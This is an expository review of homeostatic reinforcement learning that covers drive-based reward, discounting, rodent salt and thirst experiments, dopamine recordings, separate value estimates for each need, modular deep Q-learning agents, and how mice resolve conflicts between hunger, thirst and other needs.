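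### Why ordinary distance is not quite enough

Keramati and Gutkin use a more general formula, in which each gap counts as positive whether the body has too little or too much:

D = (gap₁ⁿ + gap₂ⁿ + … )^(1/m), with n > m > 1

Ordinary distance has n = m = 2, which falls just outside the condition. With only one need, a unit of water gives a reward of 1 whether the rat is short of 10 units or 2. This is a weakness, because real rats work harder for food the longer they have gone without it. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the gap, so a unit of water gives a reward of 100 − 81 = 19 when the rat is short of 10 units and 4 − 1 = 3 when it is short of 2.

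The condition on the exponents gives the theory four properties, as long as the body stays below its set points. A larger helping is more rewarding, and a helping of any size is more rewarding when the animal needs it more. A second need makes an outcome that serves the first less rewarding, as water was less rewarding to the rat that also lacked salt. Keramati and Gutkin cite findings that calcium deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus and that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. The needs compete in this way only if m is greater than 1. If m were 1, the needs would add up, and a drink would be equally rewarding however much salt the rat lacked.

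The fourth property is a dislike of risk. Suppose a rat is short of 4 units of water, and its drive is the square of the shortfall. A certain 2 units would reduce the drive from 16 to 4, a reward of 12. An even chance of 4 units or nothing would give a reward of 16 or 0, which averages 8, so the rat should choose the certain drink.

### Why maximising reward keeps the body stable

A reinforcement learner usually tries to maximise discounted reward, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. In this theory the total is:

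(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁, for example, is subtracted once and then added back multiplied by γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms gives:

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, its drive at the start. If γ is below 1, it can increase the total only by reducing the discounted sum of later drives. Maximising reward is then the same task as minimising deviation from the set points.

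The rat that lacks 3 units of water and 4 of salt could correct either deficit first. With γ = 0.9, drinking first lowers its drive from 5 to 4 to 0, for a total reward of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Taking the salt first lowers its drive from 5 to 3 to 0, for a total of 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. The formula gives the same totals, 5 − 0.1 × 4 and 5 − 0.1 × 3. The rat should therefore start with the salt, which lowers its drive faster.

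Without discounting, both orders earn 5. A path on which the drive rose from 5 to 50 before falling to 0 would also earn 5, because a punishment of 45 would be followed by a reward of 50. An agent that did not discount would therefore have no reason to avoid this dangerous detour. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as an explanation of why animals discount future rewards. But the explanation works only if brains learn from changes in drive. An agent punished at every step by the size of its current drive would avoid the detour without discounting.

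Their proof covers paths that end at the set point, but a living body keeps losing water and salt. The result also holds for a path that never ends, provided the drive stays bounded, because discounting shrinks the leftover term towards zero. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to continuous time, where −ln γ replaces 1 − γ. Its simulated agent lived in a square enclosure with two resources, grew tired from moving and from lack of sleep, and learned to regulate its internal state.

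Learning from experience could be fatal if an animal had to try every bodily state to find out which were bad. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point, did not know what their actions would do, and could move one unit either way at each step. Over 1,500 steps, none strayed more than 61 units from the set point. Each move away from it brought a punishment, which made the agent less likely to repeat that move. Whether a real animal would survive at 61 units depends on what a unit stands for.

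An agent built this way has a single objective by design, so the proof can't show whether real animals have one.

### What the theory repairs in Hull's account

Critics of drive reduction pointed out that animals often act before they have any need. In one experiment, researchers presented rats with the same cue before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The temperature drop was clear on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

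Hull's theory has trouble explaining why an animal would warm itself before it gets cold, because warming a body that is already at the right temperature increases drive. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, a small deviation now can increase the total reward by preventing a larger one later. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can also learn to do this deliberately, for example by pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals that cold is coming.

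A second criticism was that secondary reinforcers, such as the dog trainer's click, do not reduce any drive themselves. Adding a reinforcement learner addresses this because such cues can then acquire value.

The third criticism was that food injected into a vein reduces hunger but does not seem to be rewarding. A 1969 experiment had a similar result with water. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water, and the experimenter then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one. Animals that received water in the mouth for pecking the yellow key soon switched to it, but those that received water directly in the stomach did not.

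Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain calculates reward by estimating, from taste and smell, what a food or drink will do for the body. Water put directly into the stomach isn't tasted, so its estimated benefit is zero. The same reasoning would explain why animals like saccharin, whose sweetness makes the brain expect calories it doesn't contain.

This reply needs qualifying, because Grove and colleagues found that mice learned to prefer a flavour from its rehydrating effect alone. The theory can account for this if the estimate attached to each taste changes with experience. It cannot as easily explain the old electrode experiments, in which rats worked for stimulation that seemed to increase their drive.

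### Testing the theory on salt

Duriez and colleagues fitted a version of the model with only one need, for sodium. Their data came from an experiment in which sodium-depleted rats could drink from two bottles for ten minutes. Fourteen rats had a choice between sodium chloride and potassium chloride, and fifteen between sodium chloride and lithium chloride. The first group took only about a tenth of their fluid from the potassium bottle, and the researchers adjusted quantities in the model, including the set point, until it reproduced this proportion.

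The model then drank sodium and lithium in roughly equal amounts, as the rats had done. This is weak support, because the researchers had built in the assumption that the two salts taste alike and so predict the same benefit.

The comparison with dopamine is more informative, since the researchers had not fitted the model to those recordings. In five depleted rats, the dopamine response to salt in the mouth was smaller over the last five of ten infusions than over the first five. The model's reward prediction error fell by a similar proportion. But in any model of this family, prediction errors shrink as a reward becomes expected, even if the need for it stays the same. In a second comparison, sodium and lithium produced a response in both the rats and the model, and potassium did not. The differences between model and rats were not statistically significant, but with five or six animals,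 only a large difference would have reached significance.

The model also predicts that sodium-depleted rats given only lithium chloride to drink will begin eagerly and then stop as they learn that this salty taste no longer restores their sodium. But lithium chloride makes rats sick, so they might stop for that reason instead. To separate the two explanations, a control group of depleted rats could drink sodium chloride and receive a matching dose of lithium by injection, which would make them sick while the salty taste still came with sodium.

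A model with one need can't show how needs combine. In *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022) built the first version of the model that covers both water and sodium. It reproduced what mice drink when they are short of water, sodium, both or neither. For example, both real and simulated mice drink mostly water when thirsty, but also some salt solution.

The reason is that salt solution changes both needs at once. Suppose a mouse lacks 3 units of water and has the right amount of salt. With drive as ordinary distance, a drink containing 1 unit of water has these effects:

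| Salt in the drink | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | +1.00 |
| 2 units | 2.83 | +0.17 |
| 3 units | 3.61 | −0.61 |

Ozawa and colleagues found the same order in simulations of their own experiment. In thirsty simulated mice, water produced a large positive prediction error, a 1.75% salt solution produced a smaller one, and a 4.4% solution produced a negative one. When the simulated mice lacked sodium, the strongest solution produced the largest positive error and plain water produced a negative one. The simulated errors matched real dopamine responses only qualitatively, but the match included drinks that make a need worse, which Duriez and colleagues had left out.

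The Dead Sea experiment is harder for these models to explain. Uchida and colleagues acknowledge that their model takes time to change its preferences, whereas the rats ran to the salt lever at once. The delay comes from the model's stored value estimates, not from how it defines reward. Keramati and Gutkin also describe a model-based version, which could approach the lever immediately if it included the links between the lever and salt and between a salty taste and sodium.

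An agent can also switch at once if its training covered many levels of need. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes agents that keep a running count, called a stock, and try to bring it to zero. If each apple adds 1, the same agent collects three apples when it starts at −3 and two when it starts at −2. The Dead Sea rats had no comparable practice with sodium shortage.

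### What the 2025 review adds

Yoshida and colleagues argue that the theory explains a wide range of behaviour, including some that looks like a mistake. During an infection, the body lets its temperature rise above normal, which temporarily increases its deviation but helps end the illness sooner. An agent that minimises deviation over the long run should accept this kind of temporary increase. The review also describes simulated animals that learned to move without being rewarded for movement, because they couldn't reach food by staying still.

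The theory is only partly compatible with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people treat gains and losses, so the review goes too far in presenting the two as compatible. They agree that losses weigh more than gains. For an animal short of 4 units, with drive as the square of the gap, gaining 2 units reduces drive by 12 and losing 2 increases it by 20. But Kahneman and Tversky also found that people will often gamble to avoid a certain loss. For this animal, an even chance of losing 4 units or nothing would increase drive by 24 on average, compared with 20 for a certain loss of 2, so it should accept the certain loss. Keramati and Gutkin list the different treatment of risk in gains and losses among the things their formula doesn't yet explain.

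Yoshida and colleagues leave several problems open. One is how an animal that has found water should decide how long to stay and when to look for food. Another is how best to explore, which is harder to work out with several needs than with a single reward. Hunger also changes how animals treat their companions and young. The researchers think the theory could explain this, but they call this speculation. They also mention a modular alternative, in which a separate learner handles each need.

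### Where do the set points come from?

The theory assumes set points and a drive function without deriving either. Some physiologists doubt that the body has set points for quantities such as weight, and speak of settling points instead. For example, water in a bath with the tap running and the drain open will settle at some level, although nothing in the bath measures it. Keramati and Gutkin reply that an energy function whose lowest point is the settling point can describe such a system and serve the same purpose as drive. The mathematics therefore still applies, but this doesn't show that the brain computes a distance from anything. The function also has to be rewritten whenever the settling point moves, as the bath's does when the tap is turned up.

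Another reply appeals to evolution. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that natural selection fixed the set points and exponents, and that drive reflects how unlikely a healthy member of the species is to be in a given state. Under their formula, a state with a drive of 5 is about 2.7 times rarer than one with a drive of 4. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) similarly holds that these quantities are not arbitrary because the agent's survival depends on them. This is plausible for body temperature, but it doesn't give the values of the set points or exponents. Duriez and colleagues inferred their set point from behaviour, Uchida and colleagues took their exponents from earlier work without investigating them, and Yoshida and colleagues say that some requirements on the drive function are for "mathematical expediency".

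The reward also depends on the choice of units. If the rat's salt shortage were measured in units half the size, it would be 8 instead of 4, and drinking 3 units of water would earn a reward of 0.54 instead of 1. The formula doesn't specify how much salt is equivalent to a unit of water, so the modeler has to decide. Uchida and colleagues gave the two needs equal weight and acknowledged that real bodies may weight them differently.

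Some of the theory's predictions don't depend on the exact numbers in the drive function. This matters because the theory would explain very little if researchers could choose that function freely to fit each animal's behaviour. Larger helpings should become less rewarding once they overshoot the set point. An animal offered one outcome that reduces its drive and another that increases it by the same amount should first take the one that reduces it. If a lever that has been delivering 1 gram of food starts to deliver an eighth of a gram, the animal should press in a short burst, then settle into a steady rhythm faster than its original one. Older models, in which an animal acts only when it falls below its set point, predict the change of rhythm without the burst.

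### Rewards that correct no deficit

Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards with a regulatory system behind them, which leaves out novelty and perhaps company. Even food can be rewarding to an animal that has had enough, so they account for overeating by adding a bonus, T, to the reward from very tasty food. Suppose drive is the square of the distance from the set point, each helping supplies 1 unit and T is 4. An animal already at its set point gets a reward of 3 from the first extra helping and 1 from the second. A third would give −1, so the animal stops 2 units above its set point.

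The bonus describes overeating well, but with it the theory's main result no longer holds. Each helping now adds reward unrelated to the body's needs, so the agent that collects the most reward is no longer the one that stays closest to its set points. Keramati and Gutkin accept this for overeating, which they regard as a failure of regulation. It is harder to accept for curiosity or play, which are normal in healthy animals.

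The other reply is to extend the list of needs. Yoshida and colleagues cite work suggesting that circuits in the hypothalamus regulate social contact much as they regulate food and water. They also cite a proposal that people treat financial goals as set points. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* describes agents that can sense a partner's bodily state as well as their own. For novelty, Yoshida and colleagues would add a separate reward for exploring, thereby accepting that falls in drive are not the only source of reward.

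Adding a set point for every reward would make the theory impossible to refute, so each proposed set point needs its own evidence. Deprivation should make the reward stronger, as company seems to become more rewarding after ten hours alone. Too much of the reward should also be unpleasant, as water becomes for people who keep drinking after they stop being thirsty. Money would probably fail this second test, since few people find it unpleasant to have more.

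## What changes when a learner values each need separately?

A learner rewarded for reducing a single drive still stores one value estimate for each cue, and a meal or a drink can make that estimate wrong. Suppose a hungry rat has learned a value of 1 for a cue that predicts food, and then eats until food is worth nothing to it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate would fall below 0.5 only after seven more unwanted helpings. When the rat got hungry again a few hours later, the new estimate would be too low.

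An animal that remembers what leads to what can avoid this by recalculating each cue's value. But fruit flies also adjust their behaviour to hunger and thirst, and they have no cortex, where researchers think mammals do much of this planning. An animal could instead learn a separate estimate for every bodily state, but with four needs and ten levels of each, that would take 10,000 estimates for every cue.

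Beren Millidge and colleagues propose a solution that needs less computation in *Reward Bases*. The learner keeps one value estimate for each kind of reward and combines them only when it has to judge a cue or an action.

### One estimate for each kind of reward

In this model, each kind of reward has its own prediction error, which updates only the matching estimate. For salt, the error is:

salt error = salt received + γ × salt expected from the next situation − salt expected from this one

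As before, γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The estimate records how much salt is coming, not whether salt is good. Bodily state comes in when the animal adds the estimates together:

total value = water weight × water estimate + salt weight × salt estimate + …

Suppose a rat has a salt estimate of 1 for a lever that comes out just before a squirt of brine. When the rat has plenty of sodium, its salt weight is −1, so the lever is worth −1 and the rat backs away. When it is short of sodium, the weight rises to +2, and so does the lever's value. A second lever, with a sugar estimate of 1 and a sugar weight of 1, is worth 1 in both cases. The rat therefore prefers the sugar lever when it has plenty of sodium and the salt lever when it is short, although it has learned nothing in between.

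The rat only needs to remember how much salt to expect in total, not that brine follows the lever, so Millidge and colleagues class the model as model-free. Unlike a single estimate, the model still records what kind of reward is coming.

As long as the weights stay the same, keeping the estimates separate makes no difference. Suppose a path leads to 1 unit of water immediately and 1 unit of food a step later, with a water weight of 1, a food weight of 2 and γ = 0.9. A learner with a single reward values the path at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The separate estimates are 1 for water and 0.9 for food, which also give 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8. If eating then lowers the food weight to 0.5, the separate estimates give 1.45 at once, while the single estimate stays at 2.8 until the learner has walked the path several more times.

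A more flexible method, the successor representation, stores how often each place leads to every other place, and can recompute values after any change in reward. Millidge and colleagues compared it with the reward-bases learner in a simulated room of 36 squares containing three objects, only one of which was valuable at a time. When the valuable object changed, the two methods did about equally well, and both did better than a learner with a single value estimate for each square. The successor representation stored 1,296 numbers (36 × 36), while the reward-bases learner stored 108 (36 × 3).

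### Fitting the salt lever

The researchers tested the model on the Dead Sea salt experiment, in which rats ran to a lever they had always avoided. Over 100 simulated trials, one lever predicted salt, with a weight of −1, and another predicted juice, with a weight of +1. The researchers then changed the salt weight to +0.5 for the test. The simulated rat was immediately attracted to the salt lever, while a learner with a single estimate kept avoiding it.

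The model's designers chose 0.5 because it matched the rats' behaviour, so the close match in size is not evidence for the model. The change of sign is more informative, provided something in the brain can supply the right weight in a state the rat has never experienced. The model assumes that the weights are known, but its designers suggest that each could be proportional to the gap between the set point and the present level. The salt weight would then be negative in a rat with too much sodium, positive in one with too little, and zero in one exactly at its set point. A weight of zero implies indifference to salt, but rats in sodium balance find strong brine disgusting.

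Need also seems to affect how much an animal learns. Millidge and colleagues cite an experiment in which fish strongly preferred a stimulus they had first encountered when hungry to an equally palatable one they had encountered when full. To account for results like this, a second version of the model multiplies each prediction error by the current weight and learns from the product. The weight enters the learning rule twice, so it is squared. An animal with a weight of 0.5 learns a quarter as fast as one with a weight of 1, and an animal with a weight of zero learns nothing. A weight of −1 doesn't reverse learning, because its square is 1.

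This version does not easily explain Cone and colleagues' finding that depletion did not make dopamine respond to a salt cue that rats had learned while in sodium balance. If the salt weight was −1 during training, the rats should have learned a full salt estimate, and the cue should have triggered dopamine release as soon as the weight turned positive. If the weight was close to zero, they would have learned very little, which fits the dopamine result. But in that case the Dead Sea rats should not have known what their lever predicted, unless they learned it in some other way.

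### Juice, banana and 19 neurons

If the brain learns this way, different dopamine neurons should respond more to some kinds of reward than to others. Millidge and colleagues knew of only one published experiment that had recorded single dopamine neurons while an animal saw cues for distinct types of reward. In that experiment, Armin Lak and colleagues showed a monkey three pictures that predicted different amounts of juice and two that predicted different amounts of banana. The monkey's choices between pictures showed how much it wanted each reward, and its two favourites were the largest helpings of juice (0.9 ml) and banana (1.5 g).

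Across the 19 neurons, the correlation between responses to the two favourites was close to zero and slightly negative. The researchers shuffled the juice and banana trials 1,000 times, and every shuffle gave a higher correlation than the real data. Two neurons fired substantially less than usual after the picture for the large helping of banana. If all the neurons carried one common signal, both favourites should have increased their firing, and neurons that responded strongly to one should have responded strongly to the other.

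All 19 neurons responded more to pictures of rewards the monkey wanted more. In seven, the strength of this effect also depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. Chance alone would produce about one such neuron at the threshold the researchers used. The neurons' preferences were fairly stable between the first and second halves of the session (correlation of 0.69). A preference for juice or banana explained the data better than a preference for particular pictures.

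Most of the neurons responded to both rewards, in different proportions. To test whether such mixed signals defeat the purpose of separate estimates, the researchers simulated a network in which ten dopamine neurons trained 50 neurons in the striatum, where the model stores its estimates. Each dopamine neuron responded to its own random mixture of juice and banana errors. After 100,000 trials, the network's total output was close to the correct value of each picture, whether only juice or only banana was wanted.

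The axon of one dopamine neuron covers on average only 2.7% of the striatum on its side of the brain, so different neurons can send different teaching signals to different parts of it. The separation is sharper in fruit flies, where different dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant stimuli, and most of their connections stay within separate compartments.

However, nineteen neurons from one monkey are weak evidence, and the result differs from what Mamaligas and colleagues found when they imaged larger samples in mice. There, strong responses to food and water tones tended to occur together. The mice lacked only food or only water at any one time, whereas the monkey wanted both rewards, which might explain some of the difference.

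The recordings from the monkey also can't show that the brain weights its estimates by need, because the monkey's needs did not change. To test this, Millidge and colleagues used dopamine measurements that Papageorgiou and colleagues had made in rats that had filled up on either food or sugar solution. A lever that predicted the reward the rats had just filled up on triggered less dopamine on the first trial, before they had received that reward from it again. A single stored estimate could not have changed so soon. With two adjusted weights, the model reproduced the main pattern across eight measurements. A rat that remembered which lever led to which reward could have shown the same drop, so the result is evidence against a single estimate but doesn't favour separate estimates over planning.

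### What a weighted sum gets wrong

The model takes a weighted sum of rewards, so more of one can make up for less of another at a rate set by the current weights. Needs don't always work this way. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, a forum post, gives the example that eating twice as much as usual does not make up for having nothing to drink.

The weights change as the animal eats, which corrects some of these mistakes, but often too late. Suppose a rat with a food weight of 1 and a water weight of 0.8 can go to one place with ten pellets or another with three pellets and 3 units of water. The weighted sum is 10 for the first place and 5.4 for the second. If three pellets would fill the rat, the second place is better. The model values all ten pellets by the rat's current hunger, although most of that hunger will be gone by the fourth. A learner rewarded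 for reducing a single drive would avoid this mistake after experiencing both places, because its reward for each pellet shrinks as it fills up.

The list of reward types also has to exist before learning starts. This is reasonable for salt and water, which the body has special sensors for, but if an animal came to want something outside the list, it would have no estimate ready to reweight. (Millidge and colleagues suggest that brains may also learn new reward types.)

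A less obvious problem is that each estimate depends on how the animal behaved while learning it, so the weighted sum of the estimates is accurate only for that behaviour. At a junction with food to the left and water to the right, a rat that has always been hungry and always turned left will have a high food estimate and a water estimate close to zero. When the rat becomes thirsty, multiplying that water estimate by even a large weight still gives a low value, though the water is one turn away.

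The successor representation has a similar weakness. When the layout of a maze changed in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, agents that used this representation initially made much the same errors as simple model-free agents, then learned to avoid the dead ends within a few trials. Both flexible learners in the room with three objects also needed some retraining each time the valuable object changed. Millidge and colleagues attribute this mainly to rough estimates from limited experience.

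### Four networks in one agent

Separate estimates let a learner adapt when its needs change, and may also help it learn in the first place. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared two simulated agents that had to keep four bodily levels close to their set points. The agents moved one square at a time on a grid with a different resource concentrated near each corner. Each agent could see only the nine squares around it and its own four levels.

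Each level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5, and fell by 0.004 with every step. A level at its set point would therefore run out in 1,250 steps if the agent never returned to the right corner. An agent that stayed in one corner would run short of the other three resources. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

Both agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates each possible action's Q-value, the reward expected to follow it. The monolithic agent had one network, whose reward was the fall in a single drive computed from all four needs. The modular agent had four networks, each rewarded only for the fall in its own need. Every network received the same squares and all four need levels as input. The two agents were similar in size, with about 1.09 million adjustable connections each.

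They also used a discount factor of 0.5 for both agents because it suited the monolithic agent best. This favors the monolithic agent, but it makes both agents very short-sighted, since a reward ten steps away counts for only about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. The comparison may not carry over to tasks that require an animal to plan a long journey.

A reinforcement learner usually needs to try things at random at first, or it may settle on a poor habit. The researchers started each agent with entirely random moves and reduced these to 1% of moves over a period that ranged from one step to 10,000. They scored each agent by the average distance of its levels from their set points over the second half of its life. The monolithic agent did better with a longer random period. The modular agent did well whatever the period, and with a period of one step it matched or beat the best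 monolithic agents.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module helps the others explore. When the agent is very short of water, the water module's estimates dominate and the agent goes to the water corner. The other three modules then learn about places they would not have led it to. Once the water level recovers, another need takes over and the agent moves somewhere else.

In a second test, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20 halfway through the agents' lives. Neither agent had encountered such a high level before, and neither could change it. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, while the monolithic agent's were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

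Some of this difference probably comes from the drive formula rather than from separate learning. The formula raised each level's gap from its set point to the fourth power, added the results and took the square root. With one level fixed at 20, which is 15 units from its set point, the monolithic agent got almost no reward for correcting the others. If the other three levels are each 1 unit away, correcting one of them lowers the agent's drive by only about 0.002, compared with about 0.32 if the fourth level were at its set point. The module responsible for the same correction would still receive a reward of 1.

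A fairer test would add a third agent, with one network trained on the sum of the four separate rewards. If this agent handled the fixed level as well as the modular agent did, the choice of reward would explain the result, but if it did worse, the separate networks would explain it.

In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Dulberg and his co-authors reported further simulations in various environments, some of which changed over time. The modular agents again explored without being told to and coped better with change. They also kept their levels in balance as the number of needs grew. The researchers attribute this partly to exploration and partly to more efficient representation, since a network that serves one need can ignore much of what matters only to the others.

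Single-drive agents can nevertheless handle difficult tasks. Yoshida and colleagues list examples that learned from camera-like images, controlled continuous body movements and ran on a physical robot. They treat Dulberg's agents as an extension of the single-drive theory. Splitting a network can help even when there are no competing needs. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, modular agents coped with unfamiliar versions of a navigation task better than undivided ones, even after the undivided agents had trained for ten times as long. Some of the advantage in Dulberg's simulations may therefore come from the structure of the network, regardless of what each part is rewarded for.

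The researchers suggested, based on their 2023 simulations, that the same principles may explain why people have long seemed to consist of "multiple selves". The simulations make this more plausible by showing that learning about each need separately can work well, but evolution may not have produced that design. Evidence that brains learn this way has to come from experiments such as the dopamine recordings, and those results are so far mixed.

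### From four suggestions to one move

An agent with four networks still has only one body. Dulberg and colleagues used the simplest method of choosing a move, which is to add the networks' Q-values for each action and take the action with the highest total. With three needs and three possible moves, the numbers might look like this:

| Network | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 6 | 4 | 0 |
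| Salt | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Food | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 6 |

The agent goes east, although east is only the second-best move for every need. Humphrys, in a doctoral thesis, describes an arrangement in which the agent follows one module at a time and keeps switching between them. If the agent followed the module with the highest single number, it would go north instead.

The totals also depend on the scale of each reward. Doubling the water network's rewards would double its estimates, and north would beat east by 15 to 14. The modular agent therefore still has to decide how much salt is worth a unit of water, but it does so when it chooses an action rather than when it receives a reward. Combining estimates can have other drawbacks too. Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, found that agents which combine several value estimates to explore safely face a trade-off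 between safety and efficiency.

Adding Q-values has a flaw of its own, which is that it can make an agent wait when it could be collecting rewards. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a room with four dishes, one for each need, each a single step away in a different direction. Each dish gives a reward of 1 once, and γ is 0.9. If the agent goes north, it gets 1 now. Each of the other three networks values that move at 0.9² = 0.81, because the agent would need two more steps to return to the middle and reach that network's dish. The total for going north is 1 + 3 × 0.81 = 3.43. If the agent waits for a step, each of the four networks calculates its value as if the next move will be to its own dish, so the total is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. The agent therefore waits, and the same totals will make it wait again on the next step.

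In ordinary Q-learning, each network estimates what would happen if every later move served that network's need. The four estimates are reasonable separately but don't add up correctly, because the agent can't go to four dishes at once. This flaw evidently did no great harm on Dulberg's grid, where the agents kept all four levels close to their set points. The reward-bases model's estimates do add up correctly, because they describe what the animal actually did, but they go out of date when its behaviour changes.

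How the networks estimate value does affect whether a modular agent has a single objective. If each of the four networks estimated the future reward from what the agent would actually do, their sum would be an ordinary value estimate for the four rewards added together. An agent that used those sums to improve its choices would be pursuing the total reward, even though no single network received that total. With the estimates that Q-learning produces, the agent may instead wait in the middle of the room, which makes no sense under any fixed weighting of the four dishes. Dulberg and colleagues measured how well their agents stayed in balance, not how consistent their choices were, so either description could fit their agents.

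## When two needs conflict, what settles the choice?

A mouse that is both hungry and thirsty can't eat and drink at the same time. Dulberg's modular agents handled such conflicts by adding up four networks' estimates for each move and taking the move with the highest total. Trained agents of this kind are more predictable than real mice because, apart from an occasional random move, they do the same thing whenever their needs and surroundings are the same.

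### Hungry and thirsty at once

Aristotle wondered whether a person who was equally hungry and thirsty, and equally far from food and drink, would stay put. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) gave mice a similar choice. They kept 15 mice short of food and water, held each mouse's head still, and placed two spouts within equally easy reach of its tongue. A particular smell meant that a reward was available, and the mouse's first lick determined whether it got a tiny drop of water or of liquid food. The researchers salted the food so that it would do little for thirst. Each mouse kept choosing for hundreds of trials, until it wanted neither.

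The mice took one reward, food or water, many times in a row, switched abruptly to the other, and later switched back, at irregular intervals. They did not eat until they were full and then drink, serve the greater need until the two were level and then alternate, or choose at random each time. When the two needs were roughly equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time. The lengths of the runs fit a process with about a 6% chance of switching after each reward. Under that process, a run lasts about 16 rewards on average, but roughly a quarter end within five and 15% go on past 30.

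The balance of needs affected how likely a mouse was to switch, but its previous choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. However, Richman and colleagues defined thirst at any moment as the number of water rewards the mouse went on to take before it stopped, and defined hunger the same way. A mouse about to begin a long run of drinking therefore counted as thirstier, so the link between need and choice is partly built into the measure.

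A more direct test used light to switch on thirst neurons in the subfornical organ for ten seconds at a time. In two mice that were hungry but not thirsty, some bursts of light caused a switch from food to water and others had no effect, even within one session. When a mouse switched, it kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

The researchers also recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in seven mice. About 20% of the neurons fired differently depending on what the mouse would choose next, even in the second before the smell arrived, when the mouse couldn't know a choice was coming. Just before a switch, this activity predicted the choice less well.

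Richman and colleagues compare the brain's state to a particle moving over a landscape with two hollows, one for food and one for water. Hunger deepens the food hollow and thirst deepens the water hollow. Random jostling moves the particle around within a hollow and occasionally knocks it over the ridge into the other. A longer wait between choices gives the particle more time to cross, so the model predicts that mice will switch between food and water more often when they have to wait longer, and they did. Simulations also reproduced the lengths of the mice's runs of food or water choices, although the researchers had fitted three of the model's parameters to those same choices.

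In this model, a need changes the odds of each choice but doesn't determine it, so a mouse with two equal needs can still choose. Choosing the same reward many times in a row can't have saved the mice any walking, because both spouts were within reach. Mice that had to cross a chamber for every reward behaved similarly. Sticking with one reward may be a general habit that helps in the wild, where food and water are often far apart.

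### Hunger against thirst, fear and company

Other experiments have tested whether one need can override another. Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016) report in *Hunger-Driven Motivational State Competition* that hunger suppressed thirst, anxiety, fear and social behaviour in mice. A press release on Medical Xpress, *Hunger may be more motivating than thirst, anxiety, or fear* (2016), describes the tests. The researchers made some thirsty mice hungry as well, either by withholding food for 24 hours or by activating the AgRP neurons that produce hunger. These mice ate more and drank less than mice that were only thirsty. Hungry mice also spent more time in the exposed middle of an arena, or in a chamber that smelled of fox, if there was food there. Mice that had been living alone strongly preferred a chamber with another mouse to one with food when they were well fed, but hunger shifted their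 preference towards the food.

The release suggests that hunger may be at the top of a hierarchy of motivations. These experiments can't establish a fixed order, because the result must depend on how severe each need is. More severe thirst might have outweighed milder hunger. The effects also often depended on whether the mouse had access to food.

In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019) put a sexually receptive female into the home cage of each of 16 male mice for 20 minutes, with or without food. When food was present, hungrier males spent less time mating. Without food, males that had fasted for 48 hours mated about as much as well-fed ones. The males also ate less while the female was there, however hungry they were, and made up for it after she had gone. A male intruder did not reduce their eating.

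The competition seems to be between the actions available to an animal. If hunger had simply lowered the males' interest in sex, it should have done so whether or not food was present. Anxiety may be an exception. *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects* reports that mice that had gone 24 hours without food were less anxious in two standard tests, an open arena and a raised maze, which don't normally contain food.

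Bodily states can also combine in a circuit that serves one particular behaviour. In *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025) found that a few hours without food made about 60% of virgin female mice attack pups, which they normally ignore or look after. The females that attacked were no hungrier than the others, but they tended to be at a different stage of their reproductive cycle. The proportion that attacked ranged from 32% at one stage to 70% at the next.

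Hunger and reproductive hormones act on cells in the medial preoptic area, a region involved in parental behaviour. Hunger acts through AgRP neurons, which quieten these cells, and the balance between progesterone and oestradiol affects how easily they do so. When the researchers removed the oestradiol receptor from this area, every hungry female attacked pups, compared with a predicted 40%. When they removed the progesterone receptor, 23% attacked, compared with a predicted 53%. Neither change caused attacks before the mice went without food. This mechanism does not require the brain to compare the value of a meal with the value of a pup.

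### The case for a common currency

People regularly compare things that serve different needs, such as a snack and the money it costs. The common-currency hypothesis is that the brain chooses between different goods by valuing them on one scale. Much of the evidence comes from brain scans. In a 2009 experiment, Vikram Chib and colleagues scanned people while they made choices involving snacks, trinkets and money. Activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead, rose with the value the person placed on an item, whatever kind of item it was.

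Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher (2011) had people go without food and water and then choose between gambles for money, food or water. Activity in the region of the hypothalamus mainly followed the value of food, and activity in the posterior cingulate cortex mainly followed the value of money. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed both values on the same scale, so food and money that a person valued equally produced similar responses.

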